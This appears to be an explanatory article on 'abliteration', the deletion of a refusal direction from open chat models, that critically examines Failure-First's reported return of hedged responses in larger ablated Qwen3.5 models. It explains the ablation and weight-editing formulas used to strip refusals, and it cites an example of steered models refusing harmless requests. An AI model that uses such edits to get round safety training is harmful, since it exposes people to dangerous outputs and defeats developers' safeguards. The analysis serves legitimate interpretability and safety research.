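# Why Safety-Like Responses Return in Larger Language Models After Refusal Is Ablated

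## How refusal is removed from a language model and how the result is scored

Chat models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma usually refuse to write a computer virus or plan a burglary. In 2024, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, found that in many openly available models this behaviour depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations, and that deleting the direction removes most refusals. This edit is called directional ablation, or popularly "abliteration", and the edited model is called an ablated model.

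Failure-First, a project that tests AI systems for safety failures and sells assessments based on that work, later reported that in one family of ablated models, the smallest comply with harmful requests without reservation, while the larger ones increasingly add warnings and ethical caveats. Its paper *Safety Reemergence at Scale* suggests that models pick up safety-related representations from the text they read early in training, and that these are spread too widely across the network for the edit to remove. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the edit deletes and what the graders count.

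### Pretraining, post-training and the residual stream

A language model is a network of numerical weights, called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "9B" model has nine billion.

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token of a very large text corpus. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chat model by training it further on dialogues and on judgements of which answers are better. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Apparent caution could come from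 either stage, because safety training teaches refusals directly, but the pretraining corpus also contains many warning labels, medical disclaimers and arguments about ethics.

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which means that they process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a list of numbers, a vector. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small chat model at the centre of Failure-First's *Polyhedral Refusal Geometry*, has 24 layers and a vector of 896 numbers at each position. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a fixed entry from a lookup table. Each layer then makes two additions to it. An attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately:

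x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer, unless one of them adds something that cancels it. A direction in this space can therefore carry information from the components that write to it to later components that read from it.

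### The refusal direction

Many researchers suspect that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that an activation's projection onto a direction measures how much of that concept is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

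They ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the request. These are formatting markers, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's, so by then the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

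The refusal direction r is d scaled to unit length, r = d / |d|.

As a toy example, suppose the mean is (2, 1, 2) on harmful requests and (−1, −3, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The subtraction yields a different vector at every layer and every marker position, and Arditi and colleagues kept only one per model. They looked for the vector that most reduced refusal when deleted, barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests when deleted, and produced refusal when added. They also excluded vectors from the last layers. Deleting a vector that close to the output could suppress refusals just by blocking the word "I", which begins many of them, and they wanted a vector more closely tied to the decision to refuse than to the wording of the refusal.

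For speed, they estimated refusal at this stage from the probability that the reply would open with one of the model's usual refusal words. The chosen direction is therefore the one that best controls how a reply begins. The selection doesn't measure warnings or caveats later in the reply, so an edit chosen this way could remove the opening refusal and leave them in place.

Arditi and colleagues then tested how adding and deleting the direction affected behaviour. When they added the unscaled difference vector to the activations on harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they deleted the direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. In this sense, the direction is sufficient for refusal and largely necessary, since the models still refused some harmful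 requests without it.

The same method works on other behaviours, and one test of it included a good control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a difference of means to find a direction behind responses that derail, then compared deleting that direction with deleting a random one. Deleting the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but did not change the behaviour. Deleting the fitted direction removed most of the derailments, leaving 9 in one run and 5 in the other. Directions fitted separately on two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for random directions (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). The method therefore finds a real and fairly stable direction from small samples, and that direction accounts for most of a behaviour but not necessarily all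 of it.

The refusal direction, r, may not represent refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues call the term a functional description and allow that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. If r encodes the decision to refuse, an ablated model may still represent a request as dangerous and respond cautiously. Any caution that remains must have another source if r encodes danger itself.

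### Deleting the direction

Directional ablation takes an activation x, measures how much of it lies along r, and subtracts that part:

x' = x − (x·r)r

Here x·r is the dot product, the sum of the coordinates multiplied pair by pair. Suppose a harmful request gives the activation x = (2, 1, 3) in the toy model. Its component along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose dot product with r is zero. Arditi and colleagues subtract this component at every layer and every token position, using the same r, so that the model can never represent anything along r.

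The formula maps both means in the example to (0.8, −0.6, 2). In general, a single subtraction at the place where r was measured makes the average harmful and harmless activations identical, because they differed only along r. Individual activations can still differ. The edit left the third coordinate of x unchanged, and it would do the same to any information about harm that the model stores there. For example, this coordinate might be 3 for requests about weapons, 1 for requests about fraud and 2 for harmless requests. With equal numbers of weapons and fraud requests, the harmful average would also be 2, so the difference of means would be zero in this coordinate. A later layer could still use the coordinate to tell the three kinds of request apart.

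The formula also doesn't guarantee that refusal is fully removed, because Arditi and colleagues measured r at one layer and one position but deleted it at every layer and position. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests lies along another direction at some other layer, subtracting r there removes only the part of the difference that lies along r.

An editor can also build the deletion into the weights, so that the model needs no intervention while it runs. Every component that adds to the residual stream does so through an output matrix W, and the edit removes from W its ability to write along r:

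W' = W − r rᵀW

Editing a layer has the same effect as subtracting from the activations, as the toy example shows. Suppose a layer adds the vector (1, 2, 0.5) to the original activation (2, 1, 3). The sum is (3, 3, 3.5), which has a component of 4.2 along r, and ablating that component gives (0.48, −0.36, 3.5). If the layer is edited instead, its output loses its component of 2.2 along r and becomes (−0.32, 0.24, 0.5). Adding this to the already ablated activation (0.8, −0.6, 3) also gives (0.48, −0.36, 3.5).

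The proof by Arditi and colleagues holds only if the activation reaching the edited layer has no component along r. This requires the editor to treat every earlier contribution in the same way: the embedding matrix, any matrix of positional embeddings, the output matrices of all attention and MLP components, and any bias terms added to their outputs. Any matrix or bias term the editor misses can still add a component along r, which every later layer can use.

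The edit removes only one dimension, which is 1/896 of the total in a model with 896 numbers per position and a smaller fraction in a wider model, though the number of dimensions is a poor measure of how much of any behaviour they carry. Most abilities survive the edit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% before the edit and 79.8% after it, and most of the other models also stayed within the margin of error on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. All 13 models did worse on it, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points, so deleting r evidently changes some answers that were never refusals. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to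 discuss.

Directional ablation also involves no further training, so any safety-like behaviour the ablated model shows must come from weights the original chat model had already learned.

### Grading the responses

How well the edit works depends on what counts as a refusal, and automated graders handle clear cases far better than ambiguous ones. Arditi and colleagues used two scores. Their refusal score searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Their safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The scores agree on a plain refusal or a plain answer, but the researchers also show cases where they disagree. When asked for a script to break into a laboratory's systems, an ablated Qwen 72B first declined as an AI language model and then outlined the steps, so the phrase list counted the reply as a refusal and the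 classifier counted it as unsafe. An ablated Llama-3 70B, asked for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round. An ablated Gemma 7B, asked for a bomb tutorial, gave what was essentially a bath-bomb recipe. Llama corrected a false premise and Gemma just gave a useless answer, but neither reply contains a refusal phrase or anything harmful.

The Qwen reply is the kind that matters most here, and a two-way choice between "refused" and "complied" has no good place for it. Sorting replies into three grades does better:

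- Compliance: the model supplies what the request asked for, without reservations.
- Hedged compliance: the model adds safety warnings or ethical caveats and still supplies it.
- Refusal: the model does not supply it.

Failure-First labels replies COMPLIANCE, PARTIAL or REFUSAL. Its *Adversarial Robustness Assessment Services* defines PARTIAL as a reply that includes disclaimers but still contains the requested content. The project has two other labels, one for replies that look like refusals but contain harmful material and one for technical errors, which it leaves out of its rates. Language models assign most of the labels, and Failure-First acknowledges that it has no set of human-labelled examples to check the full scheme against.

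From the three grades come two versions of the attack success rate, the usual measure of how often an attempt to get past a model's safeguards works. With C compliant, H hedged and R refusing replies:

strict rate = C / (C + H + R)

broad rate = (C + H) / (C + H + R)

Suppose an ablated model receives 100 harmful requests, complies with 50, hedges on 45 and refuses 5. Its strict rate is 50% and its broad rate is 95%. Its remaining refusal, the share of harmful requests it still refuses, is 5%.

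Another model might give 50 compliant, 5 hedged and 45 refusing replies. Its strict rate is also 50%, but its broad rate is 55% and its remaining refusal is 45%. A person with bad intentions would get the material 55 times from this model, compared with 95 times from the first. A fall in the strict rate therefore shows that unreserved compliance has become rarer, but the broad rate is needed to tell whether the model is withholding more material or adding more warnings.

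The choice of rate matters in practice. Failure-First's *Silent Failures When AI Safety Mechanisms Produce Compliance Without Protection* reports a strict rate of 21.9% in the project's testing and a broad rate of 34.2%, more than one and a half times as high.

Both rates depend on the edited weights, but they can also change greatly with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation. When Arditi and colleagues tested an ablated Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the attack success rate was 22.6%. Without the prompt, it was 79.9%. The rate for an ablated Qwen 7B hardly changed, even with Llama's prompt. In at least one model, then, written safety instructions still had much of their effect after the refusal direction was removed.

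Ablated models still show some safety-like behaviour, and larger ones show more of it. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the 2024 result, that a single direction carries refusal and deleting it leaves a model with no means of holding back.

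## The reported return of safety-like responses in larger Qwen3.5 models

The claim that larger ablated models show more safety-like behaviour comes from the Failure-First project. In early 2026 the project ablated four chat models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and tested them with prompts from its own collection of attacks.

The finding has not been peer-reviewed. It appears in posts on the project's website, a preprint and a draft for a 2026 security conference, which report different figures.

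### The figures

The Failure-First post *Safety Reemergence at Scale* reports a strict success rate of 100% for the two smallest models, 78.9% at 4.2B and 47.3% at 9B. It reports a broad rate at or near 100% for all four sizes and concludes that the models "never refuse".

Adrian Wedd, the named author of the project's papers, gives the counts behind the series in *Safety is Not a Single Direction*, which lists how many replies received each grade. The table shows the post's strict rates next to the rates calculated from those counts.

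| Size | Strict rate in the post | Strict rate from the counts | Hedged | Refused | Broad rate from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 100% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.9B | 100% | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| 4.2B | 78.9% | 78.3% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| 9.0B | 47.3% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0% | 100% |

The largest disagreement is at 9B, where Wedd counts 1,095 fully compliant replies out of 2,019 (54.2%) but prints 47.3% in the same row. The lower figure probably comes from a smaller set of replies. The conference draft, *Failure-First Evaluation of Embodied AI Safety* (Wedd, 2026), gives 47.3% for 317 replies at 9B and 100% for 114 replies at 0.8B. A second post, Failure-First's *Safety Isn't One-Dimensional*, gives 54.2% at 9B, but its figures for the two middle sizes, roughly 85% and 70%, match neither column of the table. It also lists the second model as 1.5B.

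The strict rate falls to about half at 9B in every version, so these discrepancies don't change the basic observation. The disagreement about whether the ablated models ever refuse matters more. According to the counts, they refused 34 of 649 requests at 1.9B and 81 of 1,008 at 4.2B. The refusal rate rises with size from zero to 8.0%, then drops back to zero in the largest model, which supplied at least some of the requested material every time.

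The project has partly corrected its description of the effect. Failure-First records that it renamed the effect "hedging re-emergence" in an internal audit on March 11, and Wedd uses that name in the conference draft, adding that the effect is not a recovery of safety. In the preprint, however, Wedd again describes safety behaviour as returning at scale. The preprint is later than the audit, since it includes an experiment that Failure-First ran on March 23.

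### Three explanations of the same data

Failure-First gives three explanations for these figures in the same post. One is that the edit can't fully remove what the models learned from safety-conscious text in pretraining.

Another explanation, which Wedd argues for in the preprint, is that the edit deletes one refusal direction and misses others. On this account, a model has about four refusal directions, and the three that remain are too weak to matter in a small model but strong enough to produce hedging in a large one. The estimate of four comes from Failure-First's analysis of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with 20 harmful prompts, not from any of the four models in the series.

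The post's remaining explanation is that larger models add disclaimers as a matter of style. They have learned that good writing on dangerous subjects tends to include disclaimers, so they write them before supplying what the user asked for.

These explanations can overlap. For example, a habit of adding disclaimers could itself come from pretraining. They differ on whether the warnings depend on the model representing the request as harmful, and on whether safety training contributed to them. The grades are based only on the text of the reply, so they can't settle either question.

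The series also lacks the models that would distinguish between the explanations. It includes no base models, which would show how much hedging exists before post-training, and no models with several refusal directions removed. Wedd acknowledges the second gap and says the key remaining experiment is to remove each direction separately.

### Whether four models can establish a trend

Failure-First supports the trend with a Spearman correlation of −0.949 between model size and strict success (p = 0.051). Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values. From smallest to largest, the four models have size ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their strict rates in the post's figures have ranks of 3.5, 3.5, 2 and 1, because the two smallest models tie at 100% and share the top two ranks.

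Subtracting the average rank of 2.5 turns the size ranks into −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the rate ranks into 1, 1, −0.5 and −1.5. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding up gives −4.5. The squares of the two lists add up to 5 and 4.5, so

ρ = −4.5 / √(5 × 4.5) = −0.949

The correlation is therefore right for the post's figures. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if size and strict rate were unrelated. The usual approximation converts ρ into a t statistic,

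t = ρ √[(n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)]

and compares it with a t distribution that has n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of models. When n is 4, the whole calculation reduces to

p = 1 − |ρ|

which gives 1 − 0.949 = 0.051. Wedd's test of the broad rate follows the same formula, with a correlation of −0.258 and a p-value of 0.742.

This approximation works well for larger samples but poorly for only four points. In the preprint's counts, the strict rate falls at every step, so ρ is exactly −1 and the formula gives p = 0, which is more confidence than any four observations can justify.

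Four points are few enough to do the test exactly by listing every possible outcome. If size were unrelated to the strict rate, the post's four rates would be equally likely to appear in any order across the four sizes. Two of the rates are the same, so there are 4!/2! = 12 distinct orders. Only the observed order and its reverse produce a correlation as strong as 0.949 in either direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/12, or 0.167.

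The counts contain no ties, so the four models have 4! = 24 possible orders, and the exact two-sided p-value is 2/24 = 0.083. This is the lowest value possible with four models, so even a perfectly steady decline could not have met the customary threshold of 0.05. With five models, a perfectly steady decline would give 2/120 = 0.017.

A one-sided test, which counts only declines, would halve these values and give 0.042 for the preprint's counts. Such a test is fair only if the researchers predicted a decline beforehand, and Failure-First calls the decline one of its most surprising findings.

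If the 2,019 replies at 9B are independent, their strict rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance variation between replies can't explain the gap between 54.2% and 99.8%. The 9B replies do contain more hedging than the 0.8B replies. But the large number of replies doesn't help much in determining whether model size is the reason, because there are only four models to compare.

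### Different prompts and fallible graders

The number of prompts increased with model size across the series, with the four models answering 487, 649, 1,008 and 2,019 prompts from smallest to largest. Strict success therefore has the same rank correlation with the number of prompts as with the number of parameters, so that correlation can't be used to separate their effects. Wedd accepts that the unequal sets could affect the results because they may contain different mixes of prompts.

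The choice of prompts could have a large effect. Wedd also tested Qwen3-8B, an unablated model from the previous Qwen generation, on two kinds of prompt. Attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time with 59 prompts from AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, and 98.3% of the time with 60 prompts from newer attack families. Wedd suspects that the model had learned to refuse the benchmark's wording. An equal mix of the two sets would give a success rate of about 57%, and other proportions could give almost any rate between 15% and 98% for the same model. The 9B model's larger prompt set might contain more of the prompts that lead to warnings. Ruling this out would require comparing the four models on the prompts they all answered.

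The grading is another weak point, because the whole effect depends on distinguishing compliance from hedged compliance. In a separate experiment on attacks that escalate over several turns, Wedd first used Qwen3 1.7B, a small language model, to grade 20 conversations. An audit found that this grader was right only about 15% of the time. When Wedd regraded the same conversations with another small model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, the strict rate rose from 30% to 65%, the broad rate fell from 100% to 85%, and the share of hedged replies dropped from 70% to 20%.

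The first, faulty set of grades looks a lot like the results for the 9B model, with no refusals and a great many hedged replies. This shows that a change of grader can create or remove an effect of this size, though it doesn't show that a bad grader produced the Qwen3.5 figures.

Wedd estimates that the replacement grader gets 10–20% of long responses wrong, and in a check on harmless prompts it graded 12 of 39 replies as full or hedged compliance with a harmful request. If larger models write longer replies, errors on long replies could also produce a trend with size. *Failure-First Embodied AI* (Wedd, 2026), the project's annual report, names Claude Haiku 4.5 as the main grader and lists three others, including the DeepSeek model. Having people grade a sample of replies from each of the four ablated models, without knowing which model wrote them, would be a far better check than agreement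 between such graders.

### The unmodified models give nearly the same results

The most serious difficulty comes from the project's own comparison group, the four Qwen3.5 models without ablation, whose results Wedd also lists in the preprint. The next table shows both sets of results, with strict rates calculated from the counts. Wedd labels the middle sizes 2B and 4B for the unmodified models, and 1.9B and 4.2B for the ablated ones.

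| Model | Replies | Compliant | Hedged | Refused | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, unmodified | 1,882 | 1,103 | 388 | 391 | 58.6% |
| 0.8B, ablated | 487 | 486 | 1 | 0 | 99.8% |
| 2B, unmodified | 649 | 615 | 0 | 34 | 94.8% |
| 2B, ablated | 649 | 615 | 0 | 34 | 94.8% |
| 4B, unmodified | 1,040 | 821 | 138 | 81 | 78.9% |
| 4B, ablated | 1,008 | 789 | 138 | 81 | 78.3% |
| 9B, unmodified | 2,683 | 1,539 | 1,144 | 0 | 57.4% |
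| 9B, ablated | 2,019 | 1,095 | 924 | 0 | 54.2% |

(Wedd prints 57.3% for the unmodified 9B model.)

The two rows for the 2B model are identical. At 4B, the hedged and refused counts are the same, but the unmodified model has 32 more replies than the ablated one, all compliant. Failure-First's post gives a rate of 78.9% for the ablated 4.2B model, but in this table that is the rate for the unmodified model.

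Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. If ablation changed nothing and every reply were an independent draw from the same probabilities, two runs of 649 replies would have the same number of refusals about one time in 20, and two runs of about 1,000 replies would have the same numbers of both hedged replies and refusals about one time in 1,000.

The two sets may share records. Failure-First keeps all its results in one database and selected the ablated results by dataset name and the unmodified results by model name. If some ablated runs were recorded under the original model's name, both searches would return the same replies. The other rows are compatible with this, since the unmodified model has at least as many replies as the ablated one in every grade at every size. But this is weak evidence, because the unmodified sets are mostly larger.

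Mislabelling could also explain some of the odd entries. The 9B model labelled unmodified refused none of 2,683 requests, which is strange for a chat model with safety training but much less so for an ablated one. The refusals in the ablated 2B and 4B rows could have come from unmodified models.

A third possibility is that the labels are right and the edit did nothing at 2B and 4B. The editor may have chosen an ineffective direction or saved the original weights by mistake. Two copies of the same model that always pick the most probable next token would normally give the same replies to the same prompts, so the counts would match.

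Such mistakes do happen in work on modified models. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared ablated and unmodified models on 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and checked where each model file had come from. The check revealed that one pair of models had been compressed with different software, so they differed in more than the ablation, and that an outdated formatting template had garbled the prompts without warning. Failure-First also caught an error in its own Qwen data when it traced an apparent 0% success rate for Qwen3 to 77 records, 75 of which contained error messages from the service that ran the model.

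Whichever explanation is correct, the series can't isolate the effect of ablation. Showing that caution survived the edit or returned after it requires knowing how cautious the model was beforehand. If the rows are right, the 9B model hedged in 42.6% of its replies before ablation and 45.8% afterwards, so the edit hardly affected its hedging, and there were no refusals to remove. If the rows are wrong, it is unclear which replies came from an ablated model.

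Wedd notes that strict success also declines with size in the unmodified models, but says that these models can still refuse outright, an ability the ablated ones have largely lost. The counts support this only at 0.8B, where the unmodified model refused 391 requests and the ablated one refused none. From 2B upwards, strict success declines almost equally in both, from 94.8% to 57.4% in the unmodified models and from 94.8% to 54.2% in the ablated ones. The question is therefore why larger Qwen3.5 models hedge more on these prompts, whether ablated or not. The cause might be something in their training, or it might be the prompts and the grading.

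One reading of the table is more favorable to Failure-First. At 0.8B the edit appears to have removed hedging as well as refusal, since hedged replies fell from 20.6% to 0.2%, while at 9B it left hedging in place. If both comparisons were sound, hedging would depend on the refusal direction in the small model and on something else in the large one, which is close to what the project claims. But the two 0.8B models answered prompt sets of very different sizes (1,882 and 487), and the contrast holds only if the 9B rows are correct.

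Failure-First could resolve much of this by checking its own files. If the two 2B models have identical weights, the edit was never saved. If the weights differ but the two sets of 649 replies have the same timestamps, the table includes one set twice.

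## The view that the responses come from representations learned in pretraining

If larger ablated models do hedge more, something in them must still prompt the warnings once the refusal direction has gone. In its strongest form, Failure-First's argument that the source is pretraining has four steps:

1. The pretraining corpus contains many warnings, moral judgements and refusals to help.
2. A model that learns to predict this text comes to represent harm, wrongdoing and refusal.
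3. Post-training connects these representations to the assistant's behaviour, so that the model refuses requests it represents as harmful.
4. Ablation cuts the connection and leaves the representations in place. Larger models have richer and more widely spread representations, so more of their influence survives.

This would explain how the ablated 9B model can hedge so often without ever refusing. Recognizing harm no longer triggers a refusal, so the model answers. But it still represents the subject as dangerous, and pretraining text about dangerous subjects often includes warnings. A small model would represent danger more crudely and would add fewer warnings.

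### Harm and morality in base models

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction in base models. They took the direction from each of four chat models and ran harmful and harmless instructions through both the chat model and its base model. They then measured the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations at the last token. It was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. They concluded that the representation already exists after pretraining and that safety training repurposes it for refusal. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that refusal-related neurons already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base versions of four Qwen3 models.

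Such results are easy to overinterpret, as an older argument for the same conclusion shows. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) argues that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining. Its evidence is that even simple classifiers can use a model's activations to tell malicious inputs from normal ones, with accuracy approaching 80% after the first layer and exceeding 95% a few layers later. But a model has done very little processing after one layer, so the classifiers are probably detecting individual words there. Harmful instructions tend to mention explosives and malware, while harmless ones mention recipes and essays. A base model's activations could differ by subject even if the model didn't represent anything as harmful.

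Work on moral judgement is less open to this objection, because it tests whether a distinction learned from one kind of text carries over to another. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B through training, using copies published by its developer, Ai2. The paper takes the difference of means between moral and neutral text in three datasets of stories, fables and ethical scenarios. The three directions span what it calls the moral subspace. A classifier trained on one dataset worked almost perfectly on the others throughout the model's training.

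The moral directions also settled early. After 1,000 training steps, their cosine similarity to their final form in the base model was 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. The first stage of post-training, in which the model imitates example dialogues, rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757. Later stages hardly moved them. The model therefore learned to distinguish moral from neutral text well before it was trained to refuse. However, a distinction that appears so early may be fairly basic, and the classifier's accuracy was 100% at every stage, so it couldn't measure any improvement in the model's grasp of morality.

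In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 14 base and chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They derived directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity from short scenarios, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral theme. Although the models were never given the labels, the directions separated the posts in ways that matched human judgement. Yu and colleagues found that this organisation emerges in pretraining and that post-training changes parts of it. Adding the directions to a model's activations also shifted its moral judgements in predictable ways, so the representations affect what the model writes.

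### Base models that refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models often refuse harmful requests, contrary to what Arditi and colleagues had written. They gave 100 harmful instructions from the public benchmark JailbreakBench to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions, and counted the replies that opened with stock refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models.

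The researchers formatted each instruction as a dialogue between a user and an assistant so that the base model would predict the assistant's reply instead of generating more questions. Its refusals show that it has learned that assistants tend to decline harmful requests, not that it has a policy of its own. The refusal rate also depends heavily on the model and the test. In a later experiment in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused only 21% of harmful requests.

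Kissane and colleagues then tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same means. They calculated one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat version, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and applied each to the base model. Adding a direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, but also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, deleting a direction removed almost all refusals.

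The transfer from chat to base is the more informative result. A base model has had no safety training, but pushing its activations along the chat model's direction makes it refuse, so its later layers must already be able to turn activity along that direction into a refusal. Kissane and colleagues concluded that in Qwen and Gemma, chat training mostly strengthens an existing mechanism.

### Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining corpus

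One objection is that the base models could have learned to refuse from chatbots. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and people soon began posting its answers online, including its refusals, so any corpus collected since then may contain them.

Some developers also add such material deliberately. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes using Qwen models to generate part of the pretraining corpus and mixing in instruction data, as the company had done for earlier Qwen models. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the corpus to reduce unsafe text, which could also encourage refusals. If filtering removes compliant answers to harmful questions, refusals make up a larger share of the answers that remain.

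The objection is compatible with the representations coming from pretraining, since a transcript in the corpus is still pretraining text. But if a base model learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals, it learned indirectly from another company's safety training, and its behaviour doesn't show that human warnings and moral arguments would have been enough to teach it to refuse. The same doubt applies to Failure-First's Qwen3.5 models if Alibaba kept using synthetic data.

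LLaMA 1 7B is the best of the three models for testing this, because Meta pretrained it on data from before ChatGPT's release. It refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model can learn to refuse without ChatGPT transcripts. But its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations from Vicuna 7B, its chat version. When Kissane and colleagues added the direction they had taken from the base model, the model often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which they call "incompetent refusals". Phrases such as "sorry, I can't help" are common online, often from people who don't know the answer. Counting stock phrases doesn't separate that kind of reply from an objection to causing harm.

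Deleting the refusal direction did not stop the LLaMA 1 base model from refusing harmful requests. Deleting Vicuna's own refusal direction stopped it from refusing, but deleting the base model's direction in Vicuna did not. Kissane and colleagues suggest that refusal in the base model may not depend on a single direction. They also note that the base model often answers poorly in general, for example by repeating the instruction, so the difference may reflect its weaker abilities rather than the lack of chatbot text.

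Pythia 12B, whose corpus also predates ChatGPT, refused only 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were also incompetent. This short description therefore changed Pythia's behaviour by far more than most base models differ from one another.

The two older models show that ordinary text can teach a model to refuse. The evidence that base and chat models share a refusal mechanism is strongest in Qwen and Gemma, which may have learned from chatbot text, and weakest in LLaMA 1, which couldn't have learned from ChatGPT. Three models from different developers are too few to show that chatbot text explains this difference. Training otherwise identical models on different corpora would be a more direct test.

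### What post-training changes

Kissane and colleagues mainly transferred directions from chat models to base models. Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer, from base to chat, and found that it usually fails. They gave each chat model 100 harmful prompts and counted refusals after deleting either the chat model's own refusal direction or the one from its base model.

| Chat model | Refusals before deletion | After deleting its own direction | After deleting the base model's direction |
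|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction has little to do with how the chat model refuses. Adding it to the activations on harmless prompts caused refusals 8% of the time in Llama and 9% in Gemma, compared with 100% and 75% for the chat models' own directions. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has limited use in the chat model. The Qwen results fit this conclusion less well, because deleting the base direction removed most refusals. Two plausible explanations are that Qwen is the smallest of the three models and that its developer is known for putting instruction data into pretraining.

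The chat model's direction works in the base model, but the base model's direction usually fails in the chat model. The earlier toy example, where the chat model's refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), shows how both could be true. Suppose the average difference between harmful and harmless activations in the base model is (0, 1, 3). Its component along r is 0.8, so harmful instructions register along the chat model's direction, as Arditi and colleagues observed. But the difference points mostly along the third coordinate, and its cosine similarity to r is only 0.25.

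Suppose someone deletes this base direction from the chat model, whose own difference is (3, 4, 0). The difference becomes (3, 3.6, −1.2), and its component along r falls from 5 to 4.68. In general, deleting a direction whose cosine similarity to r is c leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the signal along r. Here that is about 94%, so the chat model would probably keep refusing.

Reblitz-Richardson found an even lower similarity in OLMo-3, where the finished chat model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its counterpart in the base model. This is about twice the upper limit expected from comparable random directions (0.070), so the base model contains a weak precursor. But over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 while the precursor became more stable. Post-training therefore largely built the chat model's refusal direction, which had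 not been developing gradually in the base model.

The representation of truth that models learn in pretraining survives post-training much better. In Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues found very similar truthfulness directions before and after post-training. They trained classifiers to recognise true statements in five datasets and tested them on a sixth, about cities. The classifier trained on the base model's activations was 95.9% accurate on the chat model's activations, slightly better than the one trained on the chat model (94.7%). Post-training can evidently change one pretrained representation while leaving another intact.

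These results count against the idea that safety training only strengthens an existing refusal mechanism, but they fit the four-step argument fairly well. That argument depends on the representations of harm predating post-training, but the connection from harm to refusal can be new. If post-training built that connection as a single narrow direction, it would be easy to delete, and deleting it might do little damage to anything learned earlier.

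In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's interpretability researchers described how such a connection might form. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influence one another. Some features respond to specific dangers, such as a backdoor in a computer system, and are active mostly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. These feed into more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a dialogue with an assistant, and the general features activate refusal. When the researchers extracted features using only pretraining text, they found very few related to refusal.

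They took this as a sign that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects these into a general response to harmful requests. This is the most detailed account of how they become connected, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis, and they didn't compare the model with its own base version at each stage of training.

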